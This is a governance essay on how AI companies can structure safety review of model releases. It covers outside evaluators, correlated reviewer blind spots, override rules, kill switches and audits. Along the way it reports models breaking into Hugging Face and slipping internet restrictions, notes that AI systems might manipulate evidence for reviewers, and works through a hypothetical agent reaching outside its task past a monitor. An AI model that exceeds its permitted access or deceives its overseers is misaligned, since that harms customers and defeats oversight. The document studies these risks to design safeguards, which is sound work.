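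Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold, as thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

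Here an outside reviewer and a company could reasonably disagree about whether a review was mandatory, and the company would decide. Anthropic had invited METR in anyway, and the Trust could have asked for a review. It would be safer to let any one of several people declare a model highly capable, since a missed review leaves a dangerous model unchecked, while an unnecessary one mainly takes up time. Anthropic already has this kind of rule for redactions.

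### Can the sponsor choose a friendlier reviewer?

If a company has three reviewers who miss 10%, 20% and 30% of unsafe models, assigning them at random gives an average miss rate of 20%. A sponsor who knows their habits and can choose among them will pick the most lenient, raising the miss rate to 30%. The sponsor doesn't need to pressure that reviewer, who may be entirely sincere.

Random assignment prevents anyone from choosing the reviewer, as it did in Gujarat. A company with only one or two qualified people for each type of danger may have too few to assign at random. It can still send a resubmitted model back to the reviewer who refused it, or have any new reviewer write down their own opinion and then read the earlier objection.

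AI companies choose their outside reviewers, which worries some experts, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's policy requires it to consult its board and get the Trust's approval of the reviewers it selects. OpenAI chose four evaluators for its first embedded assessments. thezvi noted that one of them, Goodfire, had reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire wanted to stay independent. An evaluator still considering such an offer would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting the buyer.

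### Is there time to do the work?

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks. METR conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, Bot Mutiny reported. Apollo plans to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce, another of the four evaluators, has six weeks for its first assessment.

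At the pace of OpenAI's Astra decisions, there isn't time to start an eleven-week study after the sponsor submits the finished model. Reviewers have to follow the model from training onwards, so that only the latest changes are new to them at the end.

The company can also set a minimum review period. The period should begin when the reviewer confirms the file is complete, so a sponsor can't leave the reviewer too little time by sending important results on the last day. If the sponsor changes the model during the review, the reviewer should decide how much of the work to repeat.

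### What if both reviewers make the same mistakes?

Two reviewers can meet all these conditions and still overlook the same danger. The earlier error rates assumed that their mistakes were independent. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of unsafe models, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ × *m*(1 − *m*),

where the correlation ρ measures how far their misses coincide. It is zero if they are independent and one if the reviewers always miss the same models. When *m* is 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

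The table shows the results if both reviewers must approve a release. It assumes that each also objects to 10% of safe models, and that those mistaken objections have the same correlation.

| Correlation (ρ) | Unsafe models released | Chance that one reviewer misses what the other missed | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 14.5% |
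| 1 | 20% | 100% | 10% |

Correlation between reviewers reduces wrongful holds, because their objections to safe models overlap more. But when an unsafe release is much worse than a delay, the company requires two approvals mainly to catch dangerous models. At a correlation of 0.5, it loses half of the protection that a second approval would add.

A shared set of tests can easily cause this much correlation. Suppose the tests fail to reveal the danger in 10% of unsafe models, so both reviewers miss those. Each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the other 90%. Each still misses 20% overall, but both miss the same model in about 11.1% of cases, a correlation of about 0.44. Adding a third reviewer who read the same results would reduce the share missed by everyone only to 10.1%.

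A second reviewer who sees different evidence could help more than a more accurate one who sees the same evidence. If the first reviewer misses 20% of unsafe models and the second misses 40%, both will miss only 8% of them, provided their misses are independent. A company choosing a second reviewer should therefore ask what that person will examine that the first won't. For instance, one could study the model's test results while the other studies what the model did during internal use.

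### Do AI reviewers share blind spots?

Reviewers may also use AI systems to summarise transcripts, grade answers or look for signs of deception. If two reviewers use the same assistant and it leaves out the same alarming transcript for each of them, both may approve the model because of the same omission.

Assistants from different developers may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options on a four-choice question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

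The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It differs from the ρ in the formula, which also depends on how often they are wrong about the same question. The models were answering test questions, not reviewing a release, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the finding casts doubt on whether a second developer's assistant gives a fully independent opinion.

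In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Models' mistakes also became more similar as the models became more capable. A developer that uses its current model to grade the next one should check some of the grades by hand, since the two probably share much of their training.

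An AI system might also deliberately mislead its reviewers, a risk Anthropic acknowledges in its policy. The company expects that once AI can automate AI research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be very good at manipulating evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof at that stage.

A company can measure shared blind spots directly by giving both reviewers, with their usual AI assistants, old or invented cases that contain known dangers. If each reviewer misses 20% of 50 such cases, they should both miss about two if their errors are independent and about six if the correlation is 0.5. Fifty cases would give only a rough estimate, but the company would learn even less from a handful of releases a year. Each reviewer should also read a random sample of the original transcripts without an assistant.

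### Can a second checker make the first less careful?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can reduce safety in three ways. One fault may disable several safeguards at once. People may neglect a duty because they assume someone else will do it, which he called social shirking. An organisation may take more risks because it feels better protected.

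Social shirking could cancel the benefit of two-party review. If two independent reviewers each relaxed until they missed 45% of unsafe models, together they would miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, which is no better than one careful reviewer working alone. The sponsor might also relax and submit models it would once have tested for longer.

Sagan's argument draws on organisational theory and particular cases, so we can't use it to estimate how much AI reviewers would relax. Sealed opinions should help because they show what each reviewer noticed alone. The company can also make each reviewer answerable for a named part of the evidence, but it shouldn't divide the work so completely that nobody checks anyone else's conclusions.

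### Can an outside review affect the decision it concerns?

People outside the company don't depend on its executives for promotion. Anthropic's policy adds rules about whom it may choose when it selects reviewers for its Risk Reports:

- They must have significant experience in testing for dangerous AI behaviour, and must understand how such tests can mislead.
- They must have reasons to be candid. A team whose success depends entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify.
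- The organisation, the individuals who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also may not have family or romantic relationships with its staff, or live with them.

Anthropic shares the Risk Report with these reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments could therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board receives the report.

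Outside comments usually come too late to affect the original decision, because the board receives an ordinary Risk Report only after the report has been approved. The comments can still lead the company to add safeguards, withdraw a hosted model or treat the next model differently. In the marginal-risk cases that need their approval, the board and the Trust could wait for the comments before deciding. The policy doesn't require them to wait, though Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board's review, and may later require this.

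METR's reviews show that an outside reviewer's judgment can arrive late. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR's review followed on 12 March, when the model was already in use. METR's review of the August Risk Report appeared on 5 November, about 16 weeks after the mid-July date of the models it assessed. METR agreed that the risk was low, but if it had found a serious danger, the warning would have come after months of use.

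A reader may also be unable to check the reviewer's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up.

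Readers therefore have to trust METR, and some critics don't. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest cover family, partners and people who share a home, but not friendships or a shared office.

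METR does have some financial independence. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it used free access to the company's models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The criticism about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to be tactful even if it doesn't need the company's money.

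### What has become of the embedded evaluators?

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company over a longer period, instead of commenting on a finished report. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment.

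Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give this access to METR. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the announced terms.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
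|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six METR staff | Varies; Apollo has six people for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records for each agreed task |
| **Contact with staff** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with some exceptions | Apollo may speak freely only to pre-approved staff, but can ask to speak to others |
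| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to Slack, and a narrow scope for each task |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | Varies; Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |
| **Power to stop a release** | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic has come much closer to its promise. METR can also publicly dispute the company's redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But so far only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The study METR published in November was a separate project that began before Amodei's promise, so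 it isn't evidence of how well the new arrangement works.

OpenAI's terms are further from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She told NPR that talking to staff helps evaluators find what they have overlooked (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

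The tasks are also narrower than those OpenAI first described. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI described four kinds of outside assessment in September, including investigations of serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. METR asked to analyse such incidents, but its first assignment covers one training run. As thezvi observed, none of the four agreements gives an evaluator the main job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. But a second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would include information on how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions.

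Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but less authority. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit, and the regulator that employs them can order the bank to make changes. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have been given information and may offer advice, but their objections aren't binding.

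### How can staff raise a concern?

Employees may notice a problem that neither the reviewers nor outsiders were asked to look for. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and any member of staff can report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose between recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

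Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly and protecting the person who made it from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates that include unsubstantiated reports, and it hears promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The company doesn't let non-disparagement agreements prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

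These channels don't fully cover disagreements about judgment. If the chief executive and the officer follow every step but approve a model that an employee considers dangerous, the employee can criticise the Risk Report during its internal review but may have no policy breach to report. A company could close this gap by letting staff send safety objections directly to the board, even when nobody has broken a rule.

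Protection from retaliation is also largely the company's own promise. California's SB 53 gives some legal protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

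Outside evaluators are not on that list of recipients, so an employee who wants to warn one may not know whether the law protects them. This uncertainty matters because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, two of whom said the company had objected to how they communicated with outside organisations. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV. If a company accepts, it should state in writing which topics employees may discuss and confirm that it won't ask evaluators who told them what.

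### What would an internal auditor add?

An internal audit team checks whether a company's own controls work. In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) recommends that AI developers set one up. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Schuett argues that it could make risk management more effective, give the board a more accurate picture and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

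He also acknowledges that an audit team costs money and slows people down, that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits, and that it depends on auditors who are able and willing to find fault. The auditors are still employees, so the board would need to control their appointment and budget as carefully as it does the safety reviewer's.

Anthropic regularly reviews how it carries out its policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. That review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were right.

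An internal auditor could use the records of many releases to find patterns that no single review would reveal. The auditor could check how many models skipped review, how often reviewers changed their sealed opinions after a meeting, and whether sponsors kept requesting the same reviewer. They could also use known cases to test whether reviewers share blind spots. The auditor shouldn't approve individual releases, because they would then be checking their own decisions.

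## How can an override exist without cancelling the review?

A company can allow overrides and still have a meaningful review if overruling an objection is harder than answering it. Someone other than the sponsor should decide whether to override, give written reasons and wait before acting. Any permission they grant should be narrow and temporary. One person should be able to stop a model quickly, but restarting it should require both parties to agree. If a mistake would be severe and irreversible, the objection should stay binding.

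### Why allow overrides at all?

Most of a careful reviewer's objections can be wrong. In the earlier example, the safety reviewer objected to 135 of 1,000 models, and 95 of those were safe. If nobody can overrule the reviewer, users go without all 95 until the reviewer changes their mind.

Delay is also expensive. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened security in the environments where it trains and tests models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this work caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. Safety research also needed the secured environments, and OpenAI prioritized moving it there.

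A reviewer with an unlimited veto could also use it to bargain, for example by refusing to sign until the company hires more people for the reviewer's department. If a launch is worth $10 million and nobody can overrule the reviewer, the company gains by granting any demand that costs less than that. If the company instead expects to win an override within three weeks, and each week of delay costs $500,000, it has no reason to concede more than $1.5 million.

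Some demands are legitimate, such as better monitoring of the model under review. The company can separate these from bargaining by requiring anyone who objects to name a danger in that model and say what would remove it.

### What should an override require?

The arbiter should not be the sponsor, the sponsor's manager or anyone whose bonus depends on the launch. Otherwise the person who proposed the release effectively votes on it twice. A board member with no role in the product would be better. A chief executive might be acceptable for releases the company can undo, but usually has too much at stake in a major launch.

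The arbiter should answer each point of the objection in writing. According to a New York Times story carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but its sources are anonymous, and OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. If the account is right, the executives explained why they were in a hurry but didn't address the danger. An arbiter who had to answer each point could still put the schedule first, but the signed answer would make that obvious.

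OpenAI has since proposed written dissent for reinforcement learning runs. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague writes a report that looks for flaws in the safety case, the structured argument that the run is safe, and assesses the risk separately. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines cover only training, not internal or external deployment. So they don't change the rule in Appendix B that the chief executive decides on releases.

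The decision record should include the objector's own unedited statement. Someone who disagrees with an objection may unintentionally summarise it badly, and the dispute over Google's Bard shows how hard it is to check an edited version later. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives it some protection against this. If OpenAI redacts evidence from Apollo's report, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, according to thezvi.

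The board should receive the objection and the arbiter's answer before the release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can't use its power to delay a release if it learns of the objection after launch.

A waiting period gives the board time to read the file and the objector time to point out mistakes in the answer. It also discourages weak appeals, since the sponsor loses the same days whatever the arbiter decides. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and has since left, wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his criticism and OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A fixed wait protects reviewers from some of the pressure to launch quickly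 because nobody has to argue for the delay each time.

Finally, an override should cover one release, with stated features, for a stated group of users, until a stated date. After that date, the override ends unless someone makes a new case for it. Without an end date, an override can become the normal rule. For example, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It sets several conditions for doing so, but no end date.

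A company can't put an end date on published weights, so it shouldn't allow overrides for them. It should also rule out overrides for hosted models that could cause severe and irreversible harm before anyone withdrew them. As calculated earlier, if an unsafe release would be 99 times as bad as a delay, an arbiter could wrongly overrule only about 2% of correct objections before appeals did more harm than good.

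### A dispute from first objection to decision

A hypothetical company wants to launch an AI agent that can edit files and run code on customers' computers. The company hosts the model. During internal use, the agent sometimes tried to open files outside its task. A second AI model, the monitor, is supposed to block these attempts, but it missed two of the first eleven.

On day 1 the safety reviewer objects in writing that the agent could delete or leak a customer's data. The reviewer would approve if the monitor missed fewer than 1% of such attempts. On day 4 the sponsor replies that engineers have retrained the monitor and that it now catches nearly everything. Neither knows the new miss rate, so they are disagreeing about a fact that a test can establish.

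They agree on the test before anyone runs it. A separate team will provoke 300 attempts while the agent edits files and another 300 while it runs code. If the monitor blocks all 300 attempts of one kind, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such attempts. The results are due on day 14.

If the monitor blocks all 600 attempts in the test, the reviewer withdraws the objection and the company launches the agent with both approvals, so no override is needed.

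A staged release can narrow an override. Suppose instead that the monitor blocks every attempt during file editing but misses 9 of the 300 (3%) during code running. The sponsor proposes a smaller release that lets 1,000 customers use the agent to edit files but not to run code. The reviewer approves this because it avoids the danger found in the test. They also agree that the company will withdraw the agent if the monitor misses anything in the first two weeks. Without a condition like this, a staged release may only be a slower version of the launch that the reviewer opposed.

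If neither does, the sponsor still wants to offer code running. Both sides accept the 3% figure, but the sponsor thinks most missed attempts would do little damage, while the reviewer fears that one leaked password could expose a customer's whole network. Another test of the monitor wouldn't settle how much of that risk to accept.

The sponsor escalates on day 18. The code-running feature stays off while the arbiter, a board member with no role in the product, reads both statements and speaks to the reviewer without the sponsor present. If the arbiter upholds the objection, the feature stays off until a better monitor is ready. In this example, the arbiter overrules the objection on day 23, but allows the feature only for 200 customers who have agreed to take part, on computers with no stored passwords, for 30 days. The rest of the board receives the file that day and has a week to stop the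 release.

| Day | What happens | What customers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer objects | Nothing |
| 4 | The sponsor answers, and they agree on a test | Nothing |
| 14 | The monitor passes on file editing and fails on code running | Nothing |
| 16 | Both approve a smaller release | File editing, for 1,000 customers |
| 18 | The sponsor escalates the remaining dispute | File editing only |
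| 23 | The arbiter overrules the objection and notifies the board | File editing only |
| 30 | The waiting period ends | Code running as well, for 200 customers |
| 60 | The override expires | File editing only, unless there is a new approval |

The limits greatly reduce the possible harm. Suppose each customer gives the agent 50 code-running tasks a day, and it tries to go beyond its instructions once in every 1,000 tasks. With 200 customers, it would make about 300 attempts in 30 days, and the monitor would miss about nine. With 100,000 customers, the monitor would miss about 4,500 in the same period.

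By day 60 the company has evidence it lacked on day 23. If the missed attempts did no damage, the reviewer may now approve. If the sponsor wants another override, it has to show what happened during the first one.

### Urgent cases and OpenAI's fast track

The company should shorten the procedure only when waiting would leave people in danger. Sponsors can almost always find another reason to hurry, such as a competitor's launch or a promise to a customer, but these are not emergencies.

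OpenAI's fast-track clause is a good example because it speeds up the Safety Advisory Group's review instead of skipping it. The clause applies only in the "rare case" that a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed.

OpenAI doesn't specify who can request the fast track, how quickly the group must finish or whether anyone reviews the decision afterwards. Because leadership can act without the group, a chief executive doesn't have to wait for the urgent report. That is useful for withdrawing a dangerous model, but it also means the chief executive could release one without waiting.

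A better clause would let leadership act alone only to stop or restrict a model. It would also set a deadline in hours and require a full review afterwards. OpenAI could add this when it replaces the framework.

### Why one person can stop a model but not restart it

A company that stops a model by mistake usually loses some hours of use and can switch the model back on, but it may not be able to undo the harm if it mistakenly lets a dangerous model keep running. One person should therefore be able to stop a model without first persuading anyone else.

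OpenAI already has something like this for research. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds. A researcher or an automated monitor can give the order, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The job's code may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. Raj (2026) explained in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room denies all requests if it fails. A fault therefore stops the work instead of leaving it unsupervised.

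Deciding to stop can take much longer than stopping. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert was about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was false or pause the activity, according to Help Net Security. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the activity continues for an hour before the 35 seconds begin, unless an automated monitor intervenes sooner. The rule is still good because staff don't need to prove that something is wrong before they pause.

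After a stop, the company has reason to doubt the evidence behind the original approval, so that approval should lapse. Restarting the model should then require approval from both the sponsor and the safety reviewer, after they read a statement from the person who stopped it. If the sponsor could restart the model alone, a stop might last only a few minutes, and if the person who stopped it had to agree, any researcher could hold it back indefinitely. If the sponsor and the reviewer disagree, they can use the same procedure as for a new release.

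OpenAI ended its 2026 pauses only after making changes. After the Hugging Face attack, it assessed workloads one at a time before letting them resume. Amelia Glaese said that staff would be unable to proceed until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training again. It resumed on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. These accounts don't name who approved the restarts.

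People will hesitate to use a stop button if they expect trouble for it, so the company should promise not to penalise anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith. It should also plan for customers who depend on the model, for example by keeping an earlier approved version ready, as OpenAI did when it rolled back its GPT‑4o update.

### When a security fix needs its own release

Suppose outsiders discover they can trick a deployed agent into sending them customers' files, and the fix is a new version of the model. Delaying the release would leave those files exposed, so waiting is no longer the safe default.

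One person can first switch off the affected feature or return customers to an earlier version that doesn't have the flaw. This often ends the emergency, so the fix can then go through the normal review. If every earlier version has the same flaw and customers can't do without the service, the company needs the new version quickly.

Whoever uses an override should still ask both the sponsor and the safety reviewer. Each can name a deputy who is always on call. The deputies need to examine only what has changed and decide whether the new version is safer than the one people are already using, which is an easier question.

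If the deputies split, the arbiter can skip the usual waiting period, release the fix the same day, and tell the board immediately. The permission should end after a week unless the full review approves the new version. The company should use that week to prepare a way to suspend the service, because going back to the flawed version would bring back the original danger.

A sponsor might be tempted to add new features to an urgent fix, so someone outside the sponsor's team, such as the head of security, should confirm that the release contains only the fix.

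### How to audit the process

A company could point to a record with no overrides as proof that its reviewers are powerful. But suppose that reviewers made five objections and the arbiter upheld all of them. If *p* is the true chance that the arbiter overrules an objection, the probability of that record is (1 − *p*)⁵. The highest rate that is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

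*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

An arbiter who overrules 45% of objections would still uphold five in a row about one time in twenty, assuming the five disputes are independent and equally likely to end in an override. To show that the override rate is below 10%, the company would need 29 upheld objections in a row, which would take almost ten years at three objections a year.

The count also leaves out objections that nobody made. Reviewers who expect to lose may stop objecting, and others may be afraid to speak. Korbak and colleagues raised the second worry after their disputed dismissals from OpenAI. In both cases, the record looks better even though the releases are no safer.

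An auditor could learn more from four other measures:

- **Objections per review.** The auditor should include informal warnings. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives might not appear in a count of formal objections.
- **Changes made because of an objection.** These include a new safeguard, an extra test or a smaller release. A reviewer who eventually approves a model may already have made it much safer.
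- **Sampled approvals.** A new reviewer examines some approved models without knowing the first reviewer's decision. This can reveal dangers that the first reviewer missed or kept quiet about.
- **Later outcomes.** The auditor checks whether the harm that an overruled reviewer predicted actually happened. The company can also keep testing some of the models it held back, to find out whether they were safe.

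These measures work best together. A fall in objections could mean that the models have improved or that reviewers have given up. If sampled approvals contain as many problems as before, the models probably haven't improved.

Random samples can miss rare problems, though. In the earlier example, the reviewer approves 865 of 1,000 models, of which 10 are unsafe. A random sample of 50 approvals would include any of those 10 less than half the time, and even if it did, the second reviewer might miss the problem. The auditor should therefore check every approval of a high-stakes model and sample only the routine ones.

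The company should measure its emergency stops as well. CIOL noted that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Frequent false alarms may lead staff to ignore the alerts. If there are no stops, either nothing has gone wrong or nobody is willing to use the system.

### Deadlock, responsibility and competition

These rules need not leave a company unable to decide. In the worked dispute, customers had part of the product after 16 days, and the arbiter settled the rest on day 23. Each step needs a deadline, and if the arbiter misses theirs, the model should stay on hold. Deadlock is still possible where objections are binding, as they are for a plan to publish a model's weights. The sponsor can then propose something less risky, such as hosted access.

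Deadlock becomes more likely as more people get a veto. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues for many veto points over training, use and release, ideally including the board and technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power. But as calculated earlier, five reviewers with a veto would hold back 41% of safe models. A company could get much of the benefit by letting many people stop a running model while only a few can veto a release.

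Another worry is that nobody will feel responsible for a shared decision. The written record helps, because the sponsor and the reviewer both sign an ordinary approval, while the arbiter signs an override and the attached statement records who disagreed and why. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI's training guidelines go further and hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident response. This could work well if those reviews don't reward finishing on time more.

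The most serious objection is that a careful company may lose its lead to a less careful one. OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. If the competitor has weaker safeguards, the public could end up less safe.

The arbiter should count competitive pressure as part of the harm of delay, but it doesn't make the model any less likely to be unsafe. The disputed model discussed earlier has an 8.6% chance of being unsafe. If an unsafe release would otherwise be 99 times as bad as a delay, competition would have to make the delay more than nine times as bad before release became the better choice. That could happen if the company would lose its lead during a long hold, but it is unlikely for a dispute that lasts a few weeks.

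A hold doesn't have to waste the work that went into a model. Thezvi reported that after OpenAI decided not to release GPT‑6.1 Astra, it hoped to use the same base model for further training and future versions. OpenAI has kept its newer requirements even though it acknowledges that they slow its releases.

Companies would have less to fear from competitors if they all followed similar rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI has not yet decided where the first limit should be or how a developer would show that it was ready to pass it.
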